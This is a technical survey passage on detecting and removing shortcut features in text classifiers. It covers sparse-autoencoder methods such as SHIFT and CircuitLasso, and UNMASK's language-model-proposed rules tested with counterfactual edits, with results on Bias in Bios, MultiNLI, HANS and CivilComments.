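The obvious unit to inspect is the neuron, a single number in a model's internal activations. But one neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites an activation $\mathbf{x}$ in terms of many more units, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

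Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every text, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In an invented example, the activation at the word "she" in a nurse's biography might be 3.1 times a direction that is active on female pronouns and names, plus 0.8 times a direction for hospital vocabulary, plus a small remainder. Nearly all the other $f_i$ would be zero.

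Training makes the remainder small while penalising the total amount of activity, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i(\mathbf{x})|.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, which is everything in the first formula except the remainder. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why the penalty tends to produce interpretable features. A large collection of texts covers a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few, so an autoencoder that can use only a few units per text works well if each concept has its own unit.

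The autoencoder learns its features without being told which concepts to look for. Marks and colleagues trained theirs for Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters, using about two billion tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained three autoencoders for every layer, each with 64 times as many features as the activation had numbers. The features failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can interpret that remainder.

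### Which features affect the answer

A feature can be active without making any difference to the classifier. Its indirect effect is the change in some measure $m$ of the output when a researcher forces the feature to zero and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

$$\text{IE}=m\big(x\mid \text{do}(f_i=0)\big)-m(x).$$

SHIFT can use the classifier's loss as $m$, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct profession. A positive effect then means that the feature helped the classifier predict the training label, whether legitimately or not.

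Measuring this exactly takes one run of the model per feature, and Pythia-70M's autoencoders have several hundred thousand features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by assuming that the loss changes along a straight line:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}=\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(0-f_i(x)\big).$$

Suppose a feature is active at 2.0 and the gradient of the loss with respect to it is −0.3 (invented figures). Switching the feature off would raise the loss by an estimated −0.3 × −2.0 = 0.6. If the loss was 0.2, it would rise to 0.8, and the probability of the correct profession would fall from 82% to 45%.

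The estimate is inaccurate where the loss doesn't change linearly. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most features but too low in parts of the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients instead, with ten steps between zero and the feature's actual value.

### Trimming the classifier

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The classifier is a single linear layer that reads Pythia's activations, averaged over the words of a biography. SHIFT has four steps:

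1. Estimate every feature's effect on the loss over the training biographies, and keep the features above a threshold. This left 67.
2. Have a person judge whether each one is relevant to the task. The person sees passages from The Pile where the feature is most active, and the words whose predicted probability changes most when it is switched off.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
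4. Optionally, refit the linear layer on the same biographies with those features still switched off.

Many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names. One of the 55 removed features was active on words about women in women's biographies, and made the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née". One of the 12 kept features was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

Marks and colleagues tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50% on this measure.

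| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Keyword method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, refitted | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

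Judging by the first two columns, the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses and about 25% of the time on the other two groups, so it had learned mostly gender. Switching off the features narrowed that gap from about 75 points to 8, and refitting narrowed it to 4. Overall accuracy then matched the oracle's, though accuracy on the worst group was still almost three points below the oracle's.

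Refitting on the same biased biographies helps because most of the activity that represented gender is gone. The linear layer is still trained on only male professors and female nurses, but it now has to separate them using the remaining activity, which is mostly about the work.

The training biographies alone can't distinguish gender from profession, so SHIFT needs outside information. Some comes from the person who judges the features, and some comes from The Pile, which presumably mentions enough male nurses and female professors for the autoencoders to learn separate features for gender and profession. An autoencoder trained only on the biased biographies would probably not have separated them.

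The keyword method, concept bottleneck probing, instead takes its outside information from a person who lists 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". The method measures how similar the model's internal representation of a biography is to its representation of each word, and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers alone. Because the person specifies the legitimate evidence, the method doesn't require a search for shortcuts. On Pythia-70M it did worse than SHIFT, but it did much better on larger models, as shown below.

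### Why neurons did not work

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons instead of features, but gave up at the second step because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. One influential neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, capital letters, and numbers, and they couldn't tell whether it contributed more to gender or to profession. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the most influential neurons in this task an average interpretability score of 36.0, and the most influential features 81.5. The raters were machine-learning researchers, and other people might have found both harder to interpret.

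Interpretation was only part of the problem. To see what a perfect judge could have achieved, Marks and colleagues used the gender labels of the balanced set to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing them still left worst-group accuracy at 41.5%. If a neuron carries information about both gender and profession, removing it to get rid of the gender information also damages the profession information.

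They chose 55 features in the same way, and overall accuracy was the same as with human judgement. The worst-group accuracy of 62.9% suggests that human judgement worked better than the labels, but it is inconsistent with the other two figures in its row. With four groups of equal size, those figures imply that no group scored below about 68%.

### Did anyone need to know about gender?

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT removes a classifier's sensitivity to unintended signals even when nobody knows in advance what the signals are. The procedure is consistent with this claim, because it used no gender labels and no biographies that broke the pattern. The person inspecting the features only had to judge whether each one was relevant to being a professor or a nurse. Someone who had never thought about gender would probably still have rejected a feature that responds to "she".

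But nobody tested that. The people who judged the features had built the training set around gender, so they knew what they would find. In a convincing test, people who knew only the task would judge the 67 features. Ideally, they would also judge features from some classifiers with no planted shortcut, to measure how often people reject useful features. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with images suggests that people would do worse without a warning.

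Gender was also an unusually easy shortcut to find because it predicted the training label perfectly, biographies refer to it often, and even a small language model represents it clearly. A weaker shortcut would have smaller effects on the loss and might not pass the threshold in the first step. A feature's relevance can also be harder to judge. For example, a feature that responds to mentions of children might reflect a stereotype about women or work on a children's ward.

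A person can judge only the features that the autoencoder has learned. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) kept only the first eighth of each autoencoder's features, and worst-group accuracy with SHIFT fell from 76.0% to 48.6%. Refitting raised it only to 57.1%. They used gender labels to help choose which features to switch off, so poor human judgement can't explain the drop.

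In practice, an autoencoder is likely to lack features for some concepts. Muhamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which a very large autoencoder had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens might need an autoencoder with a billion features. The actor's name that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in film reviews could easily be too rare to have a feature, and in that case a person reading a list of features would never see it.

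Their remedy is to train the autoencoders further on text from the relevant field. Using five biographies as a query, they retrieved 8 million similar tokens from The Pile. The specialised autoencoders raised SHIFT's worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% before refitting, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% after it. Even the first gain is hard to interpret, because the baseline and specialised versions may differ in more than their autoencoders. The baseline figures are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, while the specialised version used gender labels.

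### Benchmarks that already know the shortcut

Inspecting features by hand is slow, and researchers who want to compare dozens of autoencoders can't do it for each one. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. It scores an autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

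$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{original}}}.$$

For Marks and colleagues' result before refitting, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

In one version of the benchmark, a language model replaces the person. It reads the five words a feature promotes most and five passages in which the feature is active, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each of several named concepts. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where the model disagreed with them. Agreement was still moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model often rated features 0 for concepts they were related to.

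The faster version trains a second classifier to predict the shortcut, such as gender, and switches off the features that contribute most to that classifier, so it needs no judge. Karvonen and colleagues recommend it as a good proxy for the original method, and it may be one for comparing autoencoders. They also found that a single autoencoder of a newer design could do work for which Marks and colleagues had used many.

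However, this version starts with labels for the shortcut. It tests whether an autoencoder separates gender from profession cleanly enough for someone to remove gender alone. A high score doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed that gender was the problem. The judge version has a milder form of the same weakness, because someone has to choose the concepts that the model rates. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on human-chosen concepts can mean missing important features.

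### Larger models and a faster search

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, kept the human judgement and replaced the estimation of indirect effects. Their method, CircuitLasso, averages each feature's activity over a biography at one layer of the model, giving a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and fits a sparse linear classifier to predict the profession $y$:

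$$\min_{\mathbf{a}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(y,\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{z})+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1.$$

The penalty pushes most of the weights in $\mathbf{a}$ towards zero. A person inspects the features with the largest weights, sets those related to gender to zero, and can then refit the classifier. The search needs no gradients from the language model, so it is about seven times as fast as SHIFT on Pythia-70M (37 seconds against 258) and about eight times as fast on Gemma-2-9B. These times exclude the manual inspection, which probably takes longer than either search. CircuitLasso selected somewhat fewer features than SHIFT (59 against 71 on the largest model).

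Yin and colleagues also showed how SHIFT itself fares on larger models. These are their worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT, refitted | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, refitted | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Keyword method | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
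| Oracle | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

On the Gemma models, switching off features is not enough, and much of the improvement comes from refitting. After SHIFT, Gemma-2-2B's answers matched gender only 51.6% of the time, so it had almost stopped using the shortcut, but its overall accuracy was only 72.8%. It was probably giving one profession far too often. Refitting seems to help by moving the cut-off between the two professions, which is in the wrong place after the removal of dozens of features shifts the classifier's total score.

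On Gemma-2-9B, the keyword method equalled the best result in the table without anyone inspecting features, which weakens the case for the whole approach. It did well partly because professors and nurses do very different work, so 20 good keywords are easy to write. It would be much harder to list all the legitimate evidence that a comment is toxic or that one sentence follows from another.

All these experiments involved the same shortcut, which the experimenters knew about. Yin and colleagues came closer to an open search when they applied CircuitLasso to CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using the language model GPT-2. The feature with the largest weight in predicting grammaticality was active on words ending in "-self". This makes some sense, because CoLA's sentences come from linguistics publications and include examples such as "He said that himself was hungry".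 A classifier that treated "himself" as a sign of bad grammar would misclassify many ordinary sentences.

They also found a link between the "-self" feature and a feature for hunger and thirst in the layer before it. They call this a spurious correlation and suggest that it arises because the two concepts appear in the same sentences. Nobody would have put this pattern on a list of suspected shortcuts. It remains a candidate, though, because they did not test whether editing "hungry" out of a sentence changes the classifier's answer, or whether removing the link improves the classifier.

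### Following a shortcut through the model

Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the attention heads, rather than the SAE features, that process a shortcut in GPT-2. They used these heads to build the word scores described in the previous section. To find the heads, they ran the model on a review containing the planted actor's name, then on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender. They then copied one component's activations from the second run into the first and measured how much the answer changed. This is the original form of an indirect effect, in which the replacement value comes from a second text instead of being set to zero.

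A few attention heads in the last layers had most of the direct effect, and one had far more than the others. The model's early layers add information to the actor's name, and these heads use this information to push the output towards a label. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model in effect selects a label at the name, before processing the whole review.

To check this account, they inserted a random name and replaced only the activations along this route with those from a run with the "negative" actor's name. In positive reviews, the actor's name itself lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the copied activations alone lowered it by 11.0. In negative reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6 points and the copied activations raised it by 11.4. This route therefore carries more than half of the shortcut's effect, and other routes carry the rest.

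This is stronger causal evidence than a list of influential features, but it requires someone to suspect a name before swapping it out. The heads might still be useful for finding other shortcuts. On reviews without planted names, the word scores picked out ratings such as "4/10", a known shortcut in film reviews. It isn't clear how widely this works, because an attention head can have several functions and other heads can compensate when someone switches it off.

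### Are sparse autoencoders the right tool?

SHIFT's success on biographies became one of the main arguments that SAEs are useful in practice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) objected that there were few such results, that each came from a detailed study of a single example, and that the comparisons with simpler methods varied in rigour. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each dataset, they trained simple classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's raw activations and on its SAE features, then tested whether a developer who could choose between the two kinds of classifier would do better than one who had only the raw-activation kind.

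With plenty of data, the SAE version was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no average advantage when examples were few, when one label was rare or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, which is where one would hope interpretable features would help most.

By inspecting SAE features, Kantamneni and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, a single feature separated the two fairly well (AUC 0.82), but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. When they looked at the data, they found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They then ran an ordinary classifier, trained on raw activations, over 2.8 million tokens of general text. It too responded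 most strongly to punctuation, so they concluded that the SAE had not been necessary.

Peng and colleagues reply that an SAE's strength is producing a list of concepts when nobody knows beforehand which ones matter, and that most of these tests don't measure this. Those tests start with a known concept and use the SAE to detect it in a text, such as a mention of a basketball player, or to steer a model towards it. An SAE is at a disadvantage in detection because its features contain less information than the activations they approximate.

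Their main example is a method that looks for what predicts an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on representations of the headlines, selects the features that predict clicks, and has a language model describe each in words. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, frequent phrases or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. If the outcome were a training label instead of clicks, the same procedure would list candidate shortcuts. Researchers have since used it on the preference data used to train reward models, which a later section covers.

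The distinction explains the results on the 113 datasets, but not the punctuation case, where the concept was unknown and a simpler method also found it. In the SAE's favour, Kantamneni and colleagues tried the simpler method only after they had used the SAE to find the shortcut, and a shortcut is much easier to recognise once it is known. They also grant that an ordinary classifier yields a single direction that mixes everything it has learned, whereas an SAE can separate several patterns of different importance. That matters when nobody knows how many shortcuts there are. Neither side has yet compared the two methods on a dataset with several shortcuts unknown to the searchers.

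In the second step of SHIFT, a person decides what a feature means. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that feature descriptions can mislead. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it barely responded to the phrase in other languages. Another feature detected places in Italy, but its automatic description read "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone using descriptions like these to choose which features to remove from a classifier could keep a harmful feature or discard a useful one.

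Peng and colleagues answer that an unreliable feature does less damage in a search than in a finished classifier, because people can check what it suggests. If a feature leads someone to suspect that the classifier uses gender, they can test this without the autoencoder, either by labeling the biographies for gender or by changing "she" to "he" and seeing whether the predicted profession changes.

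## Natural language inference and toxicity: a language model that proposes shortcuts to test

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, automates both finding possible shortcuts and testing them by editing examples. A language model reads training examples and proposes patterns, and a program checks which of them predict the label. The language model then edits each predictive pattern out of real examples to test whether a classifier's answers depend on it. The patterns that the classifier depends on define the groups used to retrain it.

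Ravuru and Srivastava applied the whole procedure to BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, natural language inference and toxic comment detection. A complete run on natural language inference cost about $10 in language-model fees. Negation in the hypothesis, the best-known shortcut in MultiNLI, illustrates how each stage works.

### From a proposal to a rule

The search starts with 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs, divided evenly among the three labels. GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, reads them in batches of 40 without seeing the labels. For each batch, it proposes up to five superficial patterns, each with a description and a one-line Python expression that is either true or false for any pair. The 125 batches yield 625 candidates.

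The expression for negation splits the hypothesis at the spaces and is true if any piece is on a list of 21 words, such as "no", "not", "never" and "didn't". A program can apply this rule to a whole dataset and always gives the same answer. Language models apply such rules less reliably. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked three of them to spot simple patterns, the best agreed with a program 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% when a pattern combined several conditions.

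The rule is also literal. "Nobody" and "cannot" aren't on its list, and it doesn't match a capitalised "No" or a "not" followed by a comma.

Many of the 625 candidates were duplicates or had faulty code. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each expression with its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the ones that didn't match. This left 172 distinct rules.

### Odds ratios and replication

Next comes a statistical filter. The odds of a label are the number of examples that have it divided by the number that don't. The odds ratio compares these odds when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent. For negation, the published percentages imply roughly these counts in a held-out set of 1,500 pairs:

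| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negation word | 342 | 861 |

$$\text{OR}=\frac{158/139}{342/861}=\frac{1.137}{0.397}=2.86$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that negation is unrelated to the label. A rule must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant association with a label after correction for the number of tests. It must meet these conditions on 70% of the pairs and then again on the remaining 30%. The second test removes many of the chance findings that a search over hundreds of patterns will produce.

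Ravuru and Srivastava scored the remaining rules by averaging the rescaled logarithm of the odds ratio, the share of the label's examples that match the rule, and the share of matching examples that have the label. They grouped rules that tend to match the same pairs, took the best rule from each group, and kept the ten of these with the highest scores.

### Editing the pattern out

Before obtaining any edits, UNMASK checks each classifier on unedited pairs. It measures whether the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" more often on non-contradiction pairs that contain a negation word than on pairs without negation. All ten rules passed this check for both BERT and RoBERTa.

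A raised error rate can have causes other than the pattern, so GPT-4o rewrites pairs that match the rule, with instructions to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. A program confirms that the new pair no longer matches the rule. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without seeing the intended label, and if the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

The measure is the shift $\Delta p$ introduced in the opening section, which is the probability for the edited pair minus the probability for the original. (The formula printed in *UNMASK* subtracts the edited pair's probability from itself, which is evidently a mistake.) The model counts as using a rule if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. For negation, 421 contradictions yielded usable edits, and BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell by an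 average of 7.9 points across three training runs.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of label's pairs | BERT's shift | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Both |
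| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in just one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
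| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT therefore used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, with the same result for each pattern in all three training runs. The nine patterns amount to fewer than nine separate shortcuts, because three of the ten measure word overlap, one measures length, and the other six are variations on negation and absolute words.

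The edits also don't isolate the effect of each pattern. When a pair matches the rules for several patterns, GPT-4o removes those patterns together by default. Any hypothesis containing "no" or "none" as a separate word also matches the general negation rule, so the shift for the seventh pattern in the table includes the effect of removing negation. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each shift is an upper bound on what its pattern contributes.

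### How good are the edits?

In Ravuru and Srivastava's example, the premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The hypothesis says that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis says that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style "is unknown". It still contradicts the premise, and the program finds no negation word in it, but any reader would find two negations. The prompt forbids swapping in synonyms that aren't on the list, yet this edit passed. A classifier that responds to negation in general might treat the two versions alike, in which case the test would underestimate its reliance on negation.

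Edits can also make a classifier seem to rely on a shortcut more than it does, by changing the correct answer. A human reviewer checked 50 of the NLI edits and judged that 45 clearly kept the original label. The other five had softened a claim, for example from "never" to "rarely". If a classifier that ignored the shortcut lowered its probability for "contradiction" by 80 points on one edit in ten, the average would fall by 8 points, about as much as BERT's did for negation. The five were borderline cases, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

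RoBERTa's results on the same edited pairs are some evidence that the edits did not weaken the contradictions. For the seventh pattern in the table, BERT's probability fell by 6.8 points, while RoBERTa's average shift over the same 78 pairs was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.91). Weaker contradictions should have lowered RoBERTa's probability too.

The overlap rules require much heavier rewriting. About three-quarters of all pairs share more than two words, counting words like "the". To make the rule false for one of these pairs, GPT-4o has to express the same relation in sentences with at most two words in common. The 15-point shift may be large partly because such pairs look unusual.

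### When a strong correlation goes unused

The opening section used the pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01 as an example of a strong correlation that neither classifier depended on, but the evidence for this is weak. The published percentages imply that only about six pairs in the held-out set match the pattern, five of them contradictions. The edits came from only 27 distinct pairs, and BERT's probability still fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as for negation.

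The verdicts differ mainly because negation had many more pairs. Dividing the average shift by its standard deviation gives a measure of effect size, Cohen's $d$, that doesn't depend on the number of pairs. It can be recovered from the published test statistic $t$ and the number of pairs $n$:

$$d=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt n},\qquad d_{\text{negation}}=\frac{5.75}{\sqrt{421}}=0.28,\qquad d_{\text{always/never}}=\frac{1.64}{\sqrt{27}}=0.32.$$

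The rejected pattern has the larger effect. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test on 27 pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, though they consider the small effect consistent with the model not using the pattern. It would be safer to describe the pattern as "not shown to be used" than as "not used".

RoBERTa's near-zero shift on the seventh pattern is better evidence that a pattern can correlate with the label without the model using it. That pattern had an odds ratio of 5.39, and RoBERTa had passed the error-rate screen for it, but removing it made no measurable difference.

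Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a classifier could label correctly without the context, and edited the context so that the right answer changed. Models trained on full inputs could predict the new answer, even though the unedited part of the input still pointed to the old one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this work to more tasks and datasets and found that some models still rely on such cues. How much they do depends on the task and the data, so each model has to be tested.

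### Why the test should find nothing in film reviews

The film-review test mentioned earlier checks the edits. The search selected ten patterns of sentiment words in each of two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns had enough examples to test, and BERT used none of these 13.

This result is expected because the edit must preserve the sentiment. If GPT-4o turns "a terrible film" into "a film I regret watching", the review is still negative, and a classifier that has learned to recognise dissatisfaction will remain confident. So the result means that BERT can recognise the same opinion in other words, as the task requires, not that it ignores "terrible".

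Retraining BERT on IMDB to rely less on these patterns brought little benefit. Accuracy fell from 92.07% to 91.85% on IMDB, rose by about one point on SST-2 and fell by nearly four points on tweets. These figures come from a single training run.

The film reviews also show a weakness in the ranking. It favours common, strongly predictive patterns, which in sentiment data are words of praise and criticism. A shortcut such as a director's name would have had to outrank "excellent" to reach the top ten. Finding no shortcut among the top ten patterns is therefore weak evidence that a sentiment classifier has none.

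### Verified does not mean illegitimate

The same test's result on toxic comments is harder to interpret. CivilComments has annotations for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religions. The search did not use these annotations, but six of the ten patterns it selected were made of identity words, and together they covered every identity except male and female. A seventh was about racism and sexism as topics. The remaining three were frequent use of "you", interjections, and derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid".

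Removing co-occurring patterns together showed that both classifiers used all ten. A stricter test, which removed one pattern at a time, confirmed only nine for BERT, because removing interjections had no significant effect (p = 0.068). Removing derogatory terms had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability for "toxic" by 66.8 points, compared with 43 to 52 points for the identity and social-issue patterns.

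Calling someone an idiot is good evidence that a comment is toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava explain the sentiment result by saying that sentiment words are how the label appears in the text, and the same is true of insults. The test measures whether a classifier can reach the same answer without certain words. BERT could do this for film reviews but often couldn't for abuse without explicit insults. The remedy for this weakness is to teach the model to recognise subtler abuse, rather than making it disregard insults.

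Negation raises a similar problem. Ravuru and Srivastava describe overlap and negation as logically independent of the relation between two sentences, but Joshi and colleagues count "not" as a necessary feature. UNMASK prompts the language model for patterns that aren't essential to the task, so the model judges which patterns qualify, and no later stage checks that judgement.

### Retraining only the last layer

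Once a rule is verified, the same expression can sort the training data into groups. In the simplified table above, the smallest cell has 139 pairs. Drawing 139 pairs from each of the four cells gives a set in which negation is equally common under both headings, so the odds ratio is 1. Ravuru and Srivastava keep all three labels separate, which makes six groups per rule, and pool the balanced sets for all the verified rules.

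One way to use such a set is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label, and freeze everything before it.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set in which all the groups are the same size.

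This assumes that ordinary training has already learned the genuine features but gives the shortcut too much weight at the end. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the assumption on Waterbirds. The network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the original photographs to 93.7% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but gave too much weight to the background when both were present.

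Retraining BERT's last layer with UNMASK's groups lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points. Worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by label and negation, fell from 62.07% to 37.93%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a single layer can't correct patterns spread over three labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the same task from 65.9% to 74.7% by retraining a single layer. They used one set of groups, based on negation, whereas UNMASK pooled sets for nine rules. Pooling leaves none of the rules exactly balanced, which may be part of the problem.

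Retraining reduced BERT's reliance on the patterns. The average shift from removing them shrank by 62.3%, more than under any other method Ravuru and Srivastava measured. But a classifier that becomes less certain of everything will also show smaller shifts, so accuracy should be tested as well.

### A product of experts built from rules

The product of experts, which an earlier section described with a briefly trained model as the shortcut detector, worked better on NLI. In UNMASK's version, a small "bias-only" model sees only the true-or-false values of the verified rules. During training, its probabilities multiply those of the main model:

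$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(y\mid x).$$

As an invented example, suppose there are two labels, the rules give "contradiction" a probability of 0.9, and the main model gives it 0.5. The normalized product is 0.9. If the pair is a contradiction, the loss is $-\ln 0.9=0.11$, so training changes the main model little. If it isn't, the loss is $-\ln 0.1=2.30$, and the main model has to learn to outweigh the rules to reduce it. At test time, the main model is used without the rules.

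The best version also gave extra weight to rare combinations of label and pattern. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, from 52.41% to 64.99%, while lowering accuracy on MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.48% on HANS and gained 4.08 points. Just Train Twice, which needs no patterns, raised BERT's accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 2.

Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, but ordinary BERT labelled nearly all of them entailed. After the remedy, BERT correctly labelled 55% of the non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis merely reuses the premise's words, but only 19% of those in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise and 35% of those in which it is a complete grammatical part of the premise. The remedy weakened the shortcut, but BERT still follows it on most of these non-entailed pairs.

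It is also unclear whether finding the overlap patterns produced most of the gain. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the plain product of experts with three simpler sources of patterns: the ten single words with the highest PMI, the word statistic that Gururangan and colleagues used on SNLI; such words after UNMASK's statistical filter; and the language model's proposals without any filter. All three reached about 60.5% on HANS, compared with 63.84% for UNMASK. Single words can't express overlap, but using them still produced 8 of the 11.4 points gained on HANS, a test designed around overlap.

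The remaining lead is also uncertain, because the versions that use fewer resources had only one training run each and UNMASK's results varied widely. UNMASK's three runs scored 37%, 51% and 75% on the non-entailed pairs that reuse the premise's words, while the other versions scored about 40%.

### Toxic comments: what the groups add

Last-layer retraining worked well on CivilComments. The figures below are BERT's accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, each a combination of an identity and a label, averaged over three runs. The retrained versions differ only in the source of the patterns.

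| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 58.97% (±1.32) |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80% (±6.91) |
| High-PMI words that pass UNMASK's filter | 68.19% (±0.85) |
| Language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.10% (±4.21) |
| UNMASK | 71.84% (±1.94) |

UNMASK raised RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy from 55.66% to 72.12%, while average accuracy fell from 92.59% to 90.99%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, starting from a BERT model that scored 55.6%. UNMASK therefore matches a method that needs people to annotate identities. The small difference between the two results is weak evidence that either method is better, because they used different base models and retraining data.

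The verification stage contributed less than the search. Using all ten patterns gave 70.67%, which differed from the result with only the nine that passed the stricter test by well within the variation between runs. For RoBERTa, using all ten was very slightly better than using the nine.

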